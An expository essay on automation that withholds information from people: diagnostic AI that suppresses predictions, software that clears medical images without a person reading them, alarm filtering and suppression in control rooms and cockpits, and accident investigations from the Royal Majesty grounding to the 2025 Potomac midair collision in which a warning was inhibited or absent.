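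Each clinician handled three cases alone and then six with an AI that estimated the likelihood of each disease. For 125 clinicians, the AI showed all its predictions. For the other 134, it withheld those likely to do harm and displayed the message "the model defers to you". These clinicians first had to tick a box confirming that a withheld prediction did not indicate whether the patient had the disease.

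On conditions where the AI's prediction was potentially harmful, clinicians chose the right treatment 62 percent of the time when working alone and 50 percent when they saw the prediction. Accuracy partly recovered when the prediction was withheld. But clinicians who saw the message that it had been withheld left significantly more patients untreated for a disease they had than clinicians working alone did. The effect was strongest among those who had not used AI in their practice. Clinicians seem to have treated "no opinion" as closer to "no", even though they had just confirmed that it did not mean that.

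The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness or practice may have affected the comparison with working alone. The researchers also used the patients' known diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold, and no hospital could do that with a new patient. Even so, the result weakens the assumption, common in computer simulations of such systems, that a clinician who gets no prediction will decide as if there were no AI.

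### Images that no person reads

Some regulators let software clear an image by itself. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes. If it finds no damage above a set level, the patient can be advised to return in a year, and no eye specialist has to look at the photographs. In 2022 Oxipit, a Lithuanian company, obtained European approval for ChestLink, which issues reports on chest X-rays that it classifies as free of abnormalities and leaves the rest to radiologists.

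IDx-DR's main trial found a sensitivity of about 87 percent, measured against expert graders who had better images. So roughly one in eight patients with disease above the set level would get a negative result. The trial did not measure how many of the same patients an ordinary clinic would have missed, or how many would not have had an eye examination at all.

Plesner and colleagues (2023) made a more direct comparison in *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, using X-rays of 1,529 patients in Denmark. ChestLink classified 99.1 percent of the abnormal X-rays as needing a radiologist, while the radiologists' original reports had identified 72.3 percent as abnormal. For critical findings the figures were 99.8 and 93.5 percent. The software achieved this by clearing only 28 percent of the normal X-rays. Radiologists may leave a finding out of a report because it is old or irrelevant,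 so the 72.3 percent partly reflects what they chose to mention.

In mammography, AI can miss fewer cancers than a single human reader and still miss many. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's system on 115,973 British mammograms. The system had a sensitivity of 54.1 percent, compared with 43.7 percent for the first human reader. Both figures are low because the researchers counted cancers that appeared during 39 months of follow-up, some of which no one could have seen at the time of screening. The comparison is with one reader, but British screening normally uses two. The system was also tested at a threshold for recalling women, and a system meant only to clear obviously normal mammograms would need a much more cautious threshold.

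Diagnostic Imaging (2025) describes a retrospective study of about 31,500 examinations in which the AI's negative results were about as reliable as radiologists'. The cancers it missed tended to be small, and the researchers concluded that radiologists can probably trust its low-risk results in an annual programme. The reliability of negative results is a weak test when cancer is rare, because a system that cleared everyone would nearly always be right.

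The AI and radiologists may miss different cancers even when their miss rates are equal. In the study described by RSNA, radiologists judged 62 percent of the cancers missed by the AI to be actionable. That is about nine of every 100 cancers overall that a radiologist might have caught if they had seen the mammogram. The true number is probably lower, because a cancer is easier to recognise in a study of missed cancers than in routine work.

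The best evidence from routine care comes from a Swedish trial of a less drastic use of AI. It randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard reading by two radiologists or to a system in which AI scores determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram. Contemporary OB/GYN's *Trial shows higher sensitivity with AI-supported breast cancer screening* (2026) reports that the rate of interval cancers, those found between screening rounds, was no worse in the AI group, and that screening detected a larger share of cancers in that group. The women were ordinary patients and a missed cancer had real consequences, so the trial avoids the main weakness of the test sets. But a person still read every mammogram, and the AI group could have done well overall even if radiologists missed more cancers among the women with low scores.

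Kristina Lång, who led the trial, told AuntMinnieEurope that her team plans to run the same AI on the control group's mammograms (*AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*). The researchers can then compare how radiologists handled low-scoring and high-scoring examinations with and without the AI. They are also reviewing the interval cancers to see which were visible in retrospect. If radiologists missed more of the visible, low-scoring cancers with the AI than without it, the trial would have measured in ordinary screening the effect that Alberdi and colleagues reported in 2004.

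## How alarms are filtered in control rooms and cockpits, and how filtering was tested

Software that reads mammograms does harm when it leaves a cancer unmarked, but control rooms had the opposite problem. When something went badly wrong, so many alarms went off at once that operators could not find the few they needed. Designers began to write rules to suppress the rest.

### Two alarm floods

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost cooling water and part of its core melted. The presidential commission on the accident found that more than 100 alarms came on in the first few minutes, a count repeated in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The Effects of Alarm Display, Processing, and Availability on Crew Performance* (2000). The operators had difficulty telling which ones needed attention. A second inquiry, published as the Rogovin report, judged the alarms of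 little use that morning because so many were flashing in almost random locations. Some important ones were outside the operators' direct view and sounded just like the unimportant ones. A single button stopped all the sounds and flashing, so an operator who pressed it to quiet the room and think also lost the flashing that marked new alarms.

On 24 July 1994 an explosion and fires damaged the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. Investigators from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, found that two operators had faced 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds. HSE's short case summary, *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, says the excessive number of alarms made the operators' response less effective. It also lists display graphics that gave no overview of the process, attempts to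 keep the unit running when it should have shut down, and a control valve that was shut while the control system showed it as open.

The false valve reading shows a limit of filtering as a remedy for alarm floods. Fewer alarms would have given the operators more time to think, but any software choosing which alarms to hold back would have relied on the same reading. For instance, a rule that hid a high-level alarm whenever the outlet valve was open would have hidden it even though the valve was shut.

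Plants can remove many alarms without a filter. According to the Health and Safety Executive's *Why is alarm management an issue?*, every alarm should be useful and relevant to the operator, have a defined response, and come early enough for the operator to carry it out. If nobody can say what an operator should do about an alarm, the plant can delete it.

### From the sensor to the operator

Much of the filtering happens when designers set the limits that trigger alarms. For example, a designer might set a tank's alarm to sound only when a sensor shows that the tank is at least 80 percent full. According to NUREG-0700, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (2020) guideline for reviewing control-room designs, a limit close to the normal level gives operators more time to respond, but harmless fluctuations will set off false alarms.

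A *delay* holds back the alarm until the level has stayed above 80 percent for a set time, for example five seconds. A *deadband* stops an alarm from repeating when a reading hovers at the limit. With a deadband of two points, an alarm that came on at 80 percent clears only when the level drops below 78, so a level that wavers between 79 and 81 produces one alarm instead of dozens. Software may also compare several sensors that measure the same thing and discard a reading that disagrees with the rest. This prevents false alarms from a broken sensor, but if two of three sensors fail in the same way, the software discards the correct reading.

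An alarm that passes these checks has a priority, usually based on how soon somebody must act and how much the condition threatens safety. The designer can fix the priority in advance or let the software change it as other alarms arrive. If the software can change it, a fault that would be urgent during normal operation gets a lower priority during an emergency.

Other rules depend on what the plant is doing. Low pressure is a fault at full power but normal during start-up, so the software raises the alarm only at full power. Messages that only report a change of status go to another display, and alarms about faulty electronics can go straight to the maintenance staff. The software also groups alarms to reduce repetition. When the water level in a steam generator rises past a second, higher limit, the software drops the alarm for the lower one. It can also show the alarm for the cause of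 a disturbance and hold back the alarms for its effects.

*First-out* logic records which of several related alarms came first, so operators can see what started a reactor shutdown. According to the guideline, this is less useful when some measurements respond more slowly than others. Temperature readings tend to lag behind pressure readings, so a fault that began with overheating may appear to have begun with a change in pressure.

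Operators can also do some filtering themselves. *Shelving* hides a nuisance alarm for a limited time, for instance while a technician replaces the sensor that keeps setting it off. The next shift may then take over without knowing that the alarm can't sound.

The later filtering steps are easier to check afterwards than the earlier ones. Software that suppresses an alarm can still log it, so an engineer can later check whether it mattered. But if the alarm delay is five seconds and a level stays above the limit for only four, there is no alarm to log, and the engineer would have to search the raw sensor readings to find the event.

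If all the rules work, a plant running normally at full power has no alarms lit, which the industry calls a "darkboard". Any light is then easy to notice, but the board also stays dark if the alarm system has failed. In 1993 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission issued a notice titled "Unrecognized Loss of Control Room Annunciators", and in its guideline it now asks that alarm systems make their own malfunctions apparent. The lamp test in older control rooms finds burnt-out bulbs but does not check the signal processing behind them.

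### A tripped pump

The rule that hides the effects of a known cause is the most useful of these during an alarm flood, and probably the easiest to get wrong. Suppose pump A supplies cooling water to a set of machines while pump B stands by, and an alarm sounds if the flow to the machines stays below 80 litres per second for five seconds. When pump A trips (stops automatically), the flow will fall, so a low-flow alarm adds nothing to the trip alarm. The designer therefore suppresses the low-flow alarm while the trip alarm is active. This usually works well. The operator gets one alarm instead of two, pump B starts by itself, and the flow recovers within 15 seconds.

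Suppose the valve that should stop water running backwards through pump A has stuck open. Pump B starts and the display shows it running, but most of its water flows back through pump A instead of reaching the machines. The flow settles at 30 litres per second. Only the low-flow alarm would alert the operator to this, and the rule suppresses it until somebody clears the trip on pump A, which could take hours. Until then, she sees one alarm that she understands and a standby pump that appears to be working.

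If the flow reading is still on her screen, this is an unprompted case, and she could catch the problem by checking the reading. If the designer has moved the reading to a page that opens only when the low-flow alarm is active, the software has withheld the evidence as well as the alarm.

NUREG-0700 allows designers to suppress alarms for the consequences of an event if the event "invariably" leads to them and hiding them does not interfere with the operator's awareness of the situation. A pump trip invariably leads to low flow, but only for the first 15 seconds. After that, low flow means the standby pump has failed to restore the flow. The suppression rule would be much safer if it expired 20 seconds after the trip. The designer could also add an alarm that sounds when an expected event, such as the recovery of the flow, does not happen. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission gives the example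 of an alarm that sounds if the control rods are not fully inserted within a set time after a shutdown. Such alarms add to the flood of alarms, so designers have to choose them sparingly.

The same rule can also hide a cause as if it were an effect. If debris clogs the pipe that feeds pump A, the flow falls first and the pump then trips to protect itself. The software treats the low flow as a consequence of the trip and hides it, so the operator restarts the pump and it trips again. First-out logic would have shown that the low flow came first, if the flow sensor had responded quickly enough.

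### Take-off and landing

US certification rules for airliners distinguish warnings, which require an immediate response, from cautions, which require immediate awareness but a later response. Airliners filter alerts by phase of flight. The software behind the alerting display works out the phase from readings such as engine power, airspeed, height and whether the wheels are carrying the aircraft's weight, then looks up whether the designers chose to inhibit the alert in that phase. Galster and Parasuraman tested this kind of display on private pilots.

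On the Airbus A320, the software holds back many cautions from about 80 knots on the runway until the aircraft has climbed to 1,500 feet, and the display shows "T.O. INHIBIT" in the meantime. If the fault is still present after that, the caution appears. The software does this because a pilot at high speed has only a second or two to decide whether to abandon a take-off, and braking hard near the end of a runway can be far more dangerous than flying with a minor electrical fault. An engine fire warning appears at any time. The software holds back cautions in a similar way around landing.

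A320 pilots can also cancel a spurious caution for the rest of a flight, much as a plant operator shelves an alarm, and the aircraft lists cancelled cautions on a status page. When pilots suppress an alert because the alerting system itself has failed, US rules require a clear indication to the crew that the alert is suppressed.

Take-off inhibition ends by itself after about a minute, which is a great advantage over the pump rule, but it relies just as heavily on its inputs. If a faulty sensor indicates that an aircraft on the runway is already flying, the software may inhibit an alert that the crew needs before take-off. Investigators have examined accidents in which an inhibited or absent warning mattered.

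### Removed, hidden or ranked

Once software has judged an alarm less important, the designer still has to decide what to do with it. NUREG-0700 distinguishes three treatments:

| Term in NUREG-0700 | What the software does with the alarm | How an operator can find it |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Eliminates it | Not through the alarm system |
| Suppression | Leaves it off the display | By requesting it |
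| Dynamic priority coding | Displays it in a lower-priority group | By looking |

"Filtering" has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary use, where it might refer to any of these things. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission notes that some authors use "filtering" and "suppression" interchangeably, so a plant manager who reads that a product "suppresses 60 percent of alarms" still has to ask whether operators can retrieve them.

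The guideline accepts filtering only for alarms that have no current significance for the crew's work, including diagnosis and checking. Designers must give operators a way to see suppressed alarms that is not too complicated. For consequence alarms, such as the low-flow alarm after a pump trip, the guideline recommends suppression at most, and operators should know that the software has withheld them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Advanced Alarm Systems* (2000), which revised an earlier version of the guidance, concluded that research had strengthened the case for giving operators access to suppressed alarms.

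A filtered alarm is a withheld case, while a suppressed one falls somewhere between withheld and unprompted, as hidden material generally does.

### Tests in simulators

Much of the research behind the access rule comes from an experiment at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission described in 2000. The participants were 12 operators from the Loviisa nuclear power station in Finland, who averaged about ten years of control-room experience. Each of the six pairs of operators handled 16 simulated disturbances lasting 30 to 45 minutes, for 96 trials in all. Half the disturbances were fairly simple, such as a turbine trip, and half were complex, such as oil getting into the compressed-air system.

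The researchers varied how many alarms the operators received. In one setting, the software showed every alarm. In another, it held back nuisance alarms, such as status messages and alarms irrelevant to the state of the plant, which roughly halved the total. In the strictest setting, it also held back redundant alarms, including those for the expected effects of a known cause, and only about a quarter of the original total remained. The held-back alarms were either available on request or displayed on a separate low-priority list.

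All the crews detected the disturbances and handled them effectively. The alarm design had no measurable effect on how close the plant's pressures, levels and flows came to their ideal values. Workload and a score for the operators' actions varied somewhat with the design, mostly depending on how complex the disturbance was. The researchers ran so many statistical tests that they were wary of reading much into any single result.

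The operators' preferences were much clearer. All 12 ranked the setting with no reduction last, and ten ranked the strictest setting first. Ten also preferred suppression to the low-priority list, because the list contained little of use and they worried that it would distract them or that they would read the wrong list. But they did not want the alarms deleted, because operators use the expected alarms after a reactor trip to check that the shutdown has gone as it should. One said he favoured maximum reduction only on the assumption that the logic was 100 percent correct.

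As far as anyone noticed, the logic was correct throughout the experiment. The researchers avoided designs that made useful information unavailable, and they did not test filtering in the strict sense. They studied how well people handle what a filter passes when s, in the earlier notation, is close to 100 percent. They found no sign that a good rule harms experienced crews, although six crews are too few to rule out a modest effect. Their results cannot be used to estimate how often a crew would catch a fault that a bad rule had hidden, such as the stuck valve beside pump A.

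The operators also reported that the software had held back nothing important, but the held-back alarms were on display in only 24 of the 96 trials, and the operators had a disturbance to deal with at the time. An engineer who read the logs afterwards might have found important alarms that the operators missed.

Other comments suggest that access on request is less protective than the guideline implies. The operators disliked having alarms on pages they could not see, were reluctant to scroll to them, and often stopped scrolling when workload was high. Calling up a list of suppressed alarms takes similar effort, so in an emergency an alarm available on request may be little better than a deleted one.

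The researchers attributed the small differences in performance to good alarm designs and to the other information in the room. Operators had process diagrams and trend graphs, and one said he stopped using the alarm system once he had recognised the disturbance. If this explanation is right, suppression will do more harm in control rooms where alarms are the main source of information. They proposed testing the explanation by giving crews no alarm system in one condition and only the alarm system in another.

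In an earlier experiment, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission reviews, Baker and colleagues (1985) removed some alarms entirely. Seven two-person crews worked through 12 scenarios, using either a display of every alarm or filtered displays that omitted about half. The crews detected 81 percent of events that came early in a scenario but only 51 percent of those that came late. The filter made little difference, possibly because too many alarms remained. The filtered displays also differed in format, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the filter.

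The clearest improvement in detecting a second fault came from a Mitsubishi system that ranked alarms by colour. Red alarms required operator action, yellow ones gave cautionary information and green ones showed status. In tests that Fujita published in 1988 and 1989, nine crews of three identified the first fault no faster with the system than without it. But they detected a second fault faster in three of four scenarios, apparently because they were less fixated on the first. A second fault is also what a consequence rule is most likely to hide, because the software may wrongly classify its alarms as effects of the first.

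In one comparison, Fink and colleagues (1992) tested suppression with licensed operators on an alarm simulator. When the screen left out the alarms that normally follow a reactor and turbine trip, operators missed half as many unusual alarms as they did with an ordinary panel of tiles. One operator objected that the timing of the normal alarms helps a crew understand what is happening. EPRI, the US power industry's research institute, which ran these tests, has also described software that highlights the unusual alarms after a trip without removing any information. Highlighting would keep most of the benefit of suppression if operators did better because the unusual alarms stood out, but less of it if they mainly needed a shorter list.

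### Who approves a suppression

Outside nuclear power, most process plants work from industry standards. The main one in the United States is ISA-18.2, from the International Society of Automation (ISA). According to ISA, the 2016 edition strengthened the requirements for control systems to include the functions that good alarm management needs, and added requirements for packaged equipment, such as compressors. ISA says its committee leaders adapted the American standard into the international standard, IEC 62682, in 2014, then used that version as the starting point for the 2016 American edition.

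ISA-18.2 sets different rules for suppressing alarms depending on who does it and for how long. If a designer builds a suppression rule into the system, as with the low-flow alarm, the plant must document the rule and put any change through its formal approval procedure. If an operator shelves an alarm, the system must limit how long it stays shelved and be able to list all shelved alarms. Taking an alarm out of service for longer, perhaps for repairs, requires authorisation and a record, and the plant may need a temporary substitute. The standard recommends a target of zero alarms suppressed in any other way.

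EEMUA 191, a widely used British guide, describes five levels of alarm suppression. Power Magazine says the mildest level deals with redundant alarms, where several signals report the same status. It also argues that suppression should supplement a well-designed alarm system and not be used to keep alarms that never met the design principles.

These procedures make someone responsible for each rule, which most filters don't do. A reviewer who asks what else could cause low flow after a pump trip has a reasonable chance of thinking of the stuck valve. But reviewers approve each rule before the upset, and nobody can anticipate every combination of faults. A plant could learn more by having an engineer review the log of suppressed alarms after each serious upset and mark any that the operators should have received.

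### What a percentage reduction leaves out

Plants and vendors more often measure how many alarms they have eliminated. A 1986 survey found that designers typically aimed to halve the number. When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission reviewed the research in 2000, it found no clear evidence that such reductions helped operators perform better. NUREG-0700 still gives no target for reduction and tells designers to test the system with operators when many alarms are active.

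Filtering out a large percentage of alarms can still leave operators with too many. Applied to the 275 alarms at Milford Haven, a 75 percent reduction, the most that the Halden software achieved, would have left about 69, or one every ten seconds. Under ISA-18.2, more than ten alarms in ten minutes for one operator is a flood, and two operators sharing the 69 would each still have had over three times that rate. The percentage also doesn't show whether the other 206 were all redundant or included one that could have prevented the explosion.

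This second count matters more when software learns its filtering rules from past alarm logs. A reviewer can read the pump rule and see its assumptions, but a trained model may contain no equivalent rule to read. The logs also contain few examples of rare combinations of faults. If the model learns which alarms are unimportant from how operators responded, it will treat alarms they wrongly ignored as safe to hide, and a test against the same operators' behaviour would count those mistakes as correct.

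Intensive care, where monitors produce many false alarms, offers a better test. In a 2015 competition run by PhysioNet, a repository of medical data, entrants wrote programs to silence false heart-rhythm alarms. Experts had labelled each alarm true or false beforehand, and the scoring penalised a silenced true alarm five times as heavily as a false alarm that got through, so a program could not win by silencing nearly everything. The factor of five is debatable, since a missed cardiac arrest is surely more than five times as bad as a needless trip to the bedside, but it makes the designer's tradeoff explicit.

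Power stations have too few serious faults to build a large set of labelled examples from their own records. Their engineers can instead use a simulator to jam the valve beside pump A, trip the pump, and see whether the low-flow alarm reaches the crew.

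## Accident investigations in which a warning was inhibited or absent

When engineers simulate a fault such as a jammed valve, they already suspect that a suppression rule might hide it. Accidents expose combinations that nobody thought to test. Investigators then work out what the automation would have announced, why it did not, and what else the crew could have seen.

### The Royal Majesty

On 10 June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty, sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people aboard, ran aground on a shoal about ten miles east of Nantucket Island. Its officers thought they were about 17 miles away, in the shipping lane. Nobody was hurt, and the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) traces the error to a loose cable.

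The cable connecting the ship's GPS receiver to its antenna began to separate from its connector less than an hour after the ship left port, and by about 1:12 pm on 9 June the receiver had lost the satellites for good. The receiver then switched to dead reckoning, estimating the ship's position from its last known position, speed and compass heading. These estimates did not account for wind and current, which pushed the ship west-southwest for the next 33 hours.

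The receiver signaled the change with a one-second chirp, about as loud as a wristwatch alarm. From then on, its small screen showed "SOL" and "DR", meaning that it had no satellite position and was using dead reckoning. But the receiver was in the chart room behind the main console, so the officer on watch probably could not hear the chirp. The receiver also had a switch for a louder external alarm, which the installer had not connected.

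The receiver also marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot, made by a different company, did not read that mark. The autopilot's designers expected a GPS receiver without satellites to send blank or frozen positions, while the receiver's designers expected any device using its data to check the mark. Both assumptions had gone uncorrected because the industry's data standard had no agreed way to signal dead reckoning from such a receiver. The autopilot steered by the dead-reckoning estimates, and the console looked the same as before.

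The autopilot had its own safeguard. It continually calculated the ship's position by dead reckoning and sounded a loud alarm if the receiver's position differed by more than 200 metres. The officers knew this alarm well, because it usually went off when the GPS signal became erratic. After the cable failed, though, the receiver was also using dead reckoning, with the same speed and compass readings as the autopilot, so the two positions agreed and the alarm did not sound.

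An attempt to reduce false alarms may have helped cause the failure. The cruise line had moved the antenna four months earlier to fix the erratic signals, and the crew complained much less afterwards. But after the move, the cable lay loose on the roof of the bridge, where someone could trip over it. NTSB investigators could not determine what had pulled it apart.

### What the ship's officers could have checked

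The chart room also held a receiver for Loran-C, a navigation system that uses radio stations on land and was accurate near the US coast. The receiver showed the correct position when the ship grounded. The officers plotted the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, but they copied the coordinates from the GPS screen, so the plots were not an independent check. The captain came to the bridge several times that evening and compared the chart with the electronic map, and the two agreed because both used the same faulty GPS data.

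The chief officer testified that he compared GPS with Loran-C at 5 pm and 6 pm and found them about a mile apart. The ship had been drifting for more than 27 hours and would be 17 miles off course by 10:25 pm, which is hard to reconcile with his testimony. The NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking the two systems. A printer on the back wall of the bridge was recording courses of 197 and 0 degrees from the GPS while the ship steered 336.

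The depth sounder's alarm was normally set to sound when there was less than three metres of water under the keel. In port it would have sounded continuously, so the crew set the limit to zero there. Nobody had changed it back, so the alarm stayed silent. With the usual setting, it might have alerted the officer on watch as much as 40 minutes before the grounding. The case resembles a shelved alarm in a control room that the next shift does not know about.

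The chief officer's report also suggested that the ship was on course. He expected to pass a buoy at the entrance to the shipping lane, and at about the right time his radar showed an object at the right bearing and distance. He could not see it because of the setting sun, but he reported that the ship had passed the buoy. The object was probably a different buoy, marking a wreck far to the west of the lane.

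After 8 pm the lookouts told the second officer about a yellow light, then several high red lights, and finally blue and white water straight ahead. He acknowledged each report but did nothing. He also told the captain that he had seen the next buoy in the lane, though he had not. He later explained that the GPS showed the ship on track and that "perhaps the radar did not reflect the buoy". His radar was set to a six-mile range. When the captain switched on the second radar at 12 miles, minutes before the grounding, it showed Nantucket less than ten miles away.

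This was mostly an unprompted case. But the console did not show that the GPS had changed mode, and an officer had to walk into the next room to find out. The designers had therefore withheld that fact from an officer who stayed at the console.

The NTSB divided the probable cause among the officers' overreliance on the automation, the company's failure to train them, the design of the system and its procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on what he was told. It also suggested that the officers had come to depend on the position alarm, which was only a backup, and had stopped checking the receiver's own display. Earl Wiener and Renwick Curry had described this "primary/backup inversion" in 1980. The NTSB's recommendations included alarms that continue until someone silences them and navigation systems that compare independent position receivers.

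### A ground warning at Guam

On 6 August 1997 Korean Air flight 801, a Boeing 747, hit a hill while approaching Guam at night, killing 228 of the 254 people aboard. The radio beam that normally guides a landing aircraft's descent was out of service, so the crew had to descend in steps, using their altimeters and their distance from a beacon, and they descended too early.

Guam's radar had a minimum safe altitude warning system, software that alerts a controller when an aircraft is too low for the terrain. The FAA had inhibited it within 54 nautical miles of the radar to stop frequent false alarms. The inhibited area covered nearly all the airspace the system was meant to protect. In *Controlled Flight Into Terrain, Korean Air Flight 801* (2000), the NTSB calculated that without the inhibition the controller would have received a warning about 64 seconds before impact.

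No warning alerted either the crew or the controller to the danger. The pilots had their altimeters and the approach chart, and the controller's radar displayed the aircraft's altitude. The investigators criticised the controller for no longer monitoring the flight after he handed it over to the airport tower.

The probable cause was the captain's poor handling of the approach and his colleagues' failure to monitor it. The NTSB listed two failings by the FAA as contributing factors: its "intentional inhibition" of the warning system and its failure to manage the system adequately. The FAA's *Boeing 747-300*, an account of the accident, describes the inhibition as "due to reliability concerns" and does not mention the management failure in the same sentence. Both versions are fair about the reason for the inhibition. A warning that controllers have learned to ignore is of little use, but the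 FAA's inhibition of the system left no warning at all.

### Two cockpit warnings

The NTSB compared the Royal Majesty's officers to the crew of a Northwest Airlines jet that crashed near Detroit in 1987. That crew tried to take off in the wrong configuration, apparently relying on a warning system instead of checking the wing settings themselves. A Spanair MD-82, the same type of aircraft, crashed in much the same way at Madrid on 20 August 2008, killing 154 of the 172 people aboard.

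The pilots had not extended the flaps and slats, the panels that give a wing enough lift at low speed. A take-off warning should have sounded when they advanced the throttles. Designers inhibit this warning in flight, when retracted flaps are normal, and on the MD-82 an electrical relay indicates whether the aircraft is in the air. The same relay controls the heating of an outside temperature probe, which should be off on the ground. Earlier that day the crew had returned to the stand because the probe was overheating, and a mechanic had disconnected the heater, as the rules allowed. A relay wrongly signalling "in flight" would explain both the overheating probe and the missing warning. Spain's accident investigation commission considered this possibility but could not establish why the warning had failed.

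The flap position was an unprompted case, because the lever and the indicators were in front of the pilots. Their checklists also covered the flaps, but the captain had interrupted one at that item, and the first officer apparently recited the expected settings from another without looking. The failure of the warning system was a withheld case, because nothing in the cockpit showed that the system was not working. A test would have revealed the failure. After the Detroit crash, the manufacturer had recommended testing the system before every flight, but Spanair's procedures did not require this. The commission cited both the crew's mistakes and the absence of the warning in its account of the cause.

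Air France flight 447 is a more unusual case because its warning worked at first. On 1 June 2009, ice blocked the Airbus A330's speed sensors over the Atlantic, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilot flying pulled the nose up until the wings stalled. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, then stopped even though the aircraft was still stalled. The aircraft hit the sea about three minutes later, killing all 228 people aboard.

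The warning depended on vanes that measure the angle at which air meets the aircraft. At low speed the airflow is too weak for the vanes to be reliable, so the designers had the software reject their readings below a measured speed of 60 knots to prevent false warnings. But a stall can be severe enough to bring the measured speed below 60 knots, which stops the warning. When the pilot briefly lowered the nose, which was the correct response, the speed rose and the warning came back.

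The altimeters showed the aircraft falling, and the displays showed its nose pointing up, so the crew could have recognised the stall without a warning. No cockpit display showed the angle of the airflow, which would have identified the stall most directly. France's accident investigation bureau gave most weight to the crew's failure to diagnose the stall and respond. It also recommended a review of how stall warnings behave at very low measured speeds. Inhibiting the warning probably made a late recovery harder, but it can't explain why the crew did not recover during the 54 seconds before the inhibition took effect.

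### The general alarm on Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, gas from an oil well in the Gulf of Mexico reached the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon and exploded, killing 11 workers. Detectors on the rig could have set off the general alarm automatically. The rig's chief electronics technician, Mike Williams, told investigators that someone had set this function to "inhibited" because managers did not want false alarms waking people at three in the morning. The detectors still showed gas on a panel on the bridge, where an officer had to decide whether to sound the alarm. Transocean, the rig's owner, defended manual activation as normal practice at sea.

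Under this setting, the automation showed the danger to the bridge crew on a panel full of gas alarms, but it gave people asleep in their cabins no warning to act on. They depended on the crew deciding to sound the general alarm. No one sounded it until after the explosions began.

The US Coast Guard's investigators were at least as concerned that shutting down the engines, which could ignite the gas, was also a manual step. The gas detectors did not trigger a shutdown automatically, and the bridge crew had no training or procedure for deciding when to do it. The investigators thought that an immediate shutdown might have prevented or delayed the explosions in the engine area. An automatic general alarm would not have stopped the blowout, but it might have given some people time to move away, even though the gas alarms came only about two minutes before the first explosion.

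### The collision near Washington

On 29 January 2025 a regional jet landing at Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport collided with a US Army helicopter about 278 feet above the Potomac River. All 67 people on the two aircraft died.

The jet carried TCAS II, a collision-avoidance system with two levels of alert. A *traffic advisory* announces "Traffic, traffic", and pilots should respond by looking for the other aircraft. A *resolution advisory* tells them to climb, descend or level off, and they must obey at once. The crew received a traffic advisory about 20 seconds before the collision, according to the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026). They never received a resolution advisory, because TCAS II inhibits them below 900 feet above the ground during descent and below 1,100 feet during climb. Pilots may not manoeuvre on a traffic advisory alone, according to an NTSB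 presentation on the human side of the accident (2026).

*Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Wagner, 2026) describes the altitude limits as a tradeoff to minimise nuisance alerts. When engineers designed the system, an aircraft waiting to take off could trigger a resolution advisory in one that was landing. Modern transponders can transmit whether an aircraft is on the ground, which would remove some of these alerts, but nobody had adjusted the limits. The NTSB adds that resolution advisories are frequent when pilots are safely keeping their aircraft apart by sight, as they often did near this airport.

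The table lists the alerts that people received and those that other equipment would have given in the investigators' simulations.

| Seconds before collision | What happened | What other equipment would have done |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | | A traffic system in the jet announces the helicopter's direction and distance |
| 48 | | An app on the helicopter pilots' tablets gives an alert |
| 35 | | The traffic system in the jet gives a second alert |
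| 28 | | ACAS Xa, a newer collision-avoidance system, gives the jet a traffic advisory |
| 26 | A conflict alert appears on the controller's radar display | |
| 20 | TCAS gives the jet a traffic advisory | |
| 1 | The jet's crew notice the helicopter | |

The helicopter pilots probably had the tablets strapped to their thighs, but an alert from the app would not have reached them through their helmets. Their aircraft had no built-in system to warn them of traffic. The controller asked whether they had the jet in sight, and they said yes. He also told them to pass behind it, but one of them pressed a transmit button for 0.8 seconds and blocked those words. He did not warn the jet's crew about the helicopter.

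The automation alerted the jet's crew to nearby traffic but withheld the severity of the conflict and the instruction to avoid it. In principle, the crew could also have seen the helicopter through the windows, but at night its lights hardly moved against those of the city.

The NTSB gave the inhibition limited causal weight. In its probable cause, it first listed the FAA's decision to place a helicopter route close to a runway approach and its failure to act on known risks. It then listed overreliance on pilots keeping apart by sight, the helicopter crew's failure to do so, the controllers' workload, and the Army's failure to warn its pilots about altimeter errors. It listed the limitations of the alerting systems on both aircraft after these, as a contributing factor. The investigators also found that TCAS worked as designed but did not prevent the collision because of its alert criteria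 and altitude limits.

The helicopter was not broadcasting its position by ADS-B, a satellite-based tracking system. The investigators concluded that this made no difference because the jet had no equipment to receive the broadcast and radar was tracking the helicopter anyway.

### The limits of accident reports as evidence

Accident reports are good evidence of how an inhibition can fail. The depth alarm kept its harbour setting at sea, and TCAS kept limits that engineers had set for older transponders. The A330's software treated the vanes as unreliable when the speed reading was low, but the low reading was a sign of the stall. In each case the inhibition depended on a condition that had changed or did not mean what the designers had assumed. A designer could look for the same weakness in another system without knowing how common it is.

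These six accident reports can't show how often crews catch a danger that no warning announces, which is h₀ in the earlier arithmetic. Investigators chose these cases because people died or a ship ran aground, and the crews missed the danger in all six. If an officer on another ship noticed "DR" on the receiver after an hour and fixed the cable, nobody wrote a report about it.

The Washington investigation partly avoids this problem, because the NTSB also examined flights that landed safely. Radar data from January 2018 to February 2025 showed 348 occasions on which helicopters on two routes near the airport came within 500 feet of an aeroplane. At most one of these was the accident. The figures show that the FAA had plenty of warning, but that the arrangement usually worked, which is probably why it lasted.

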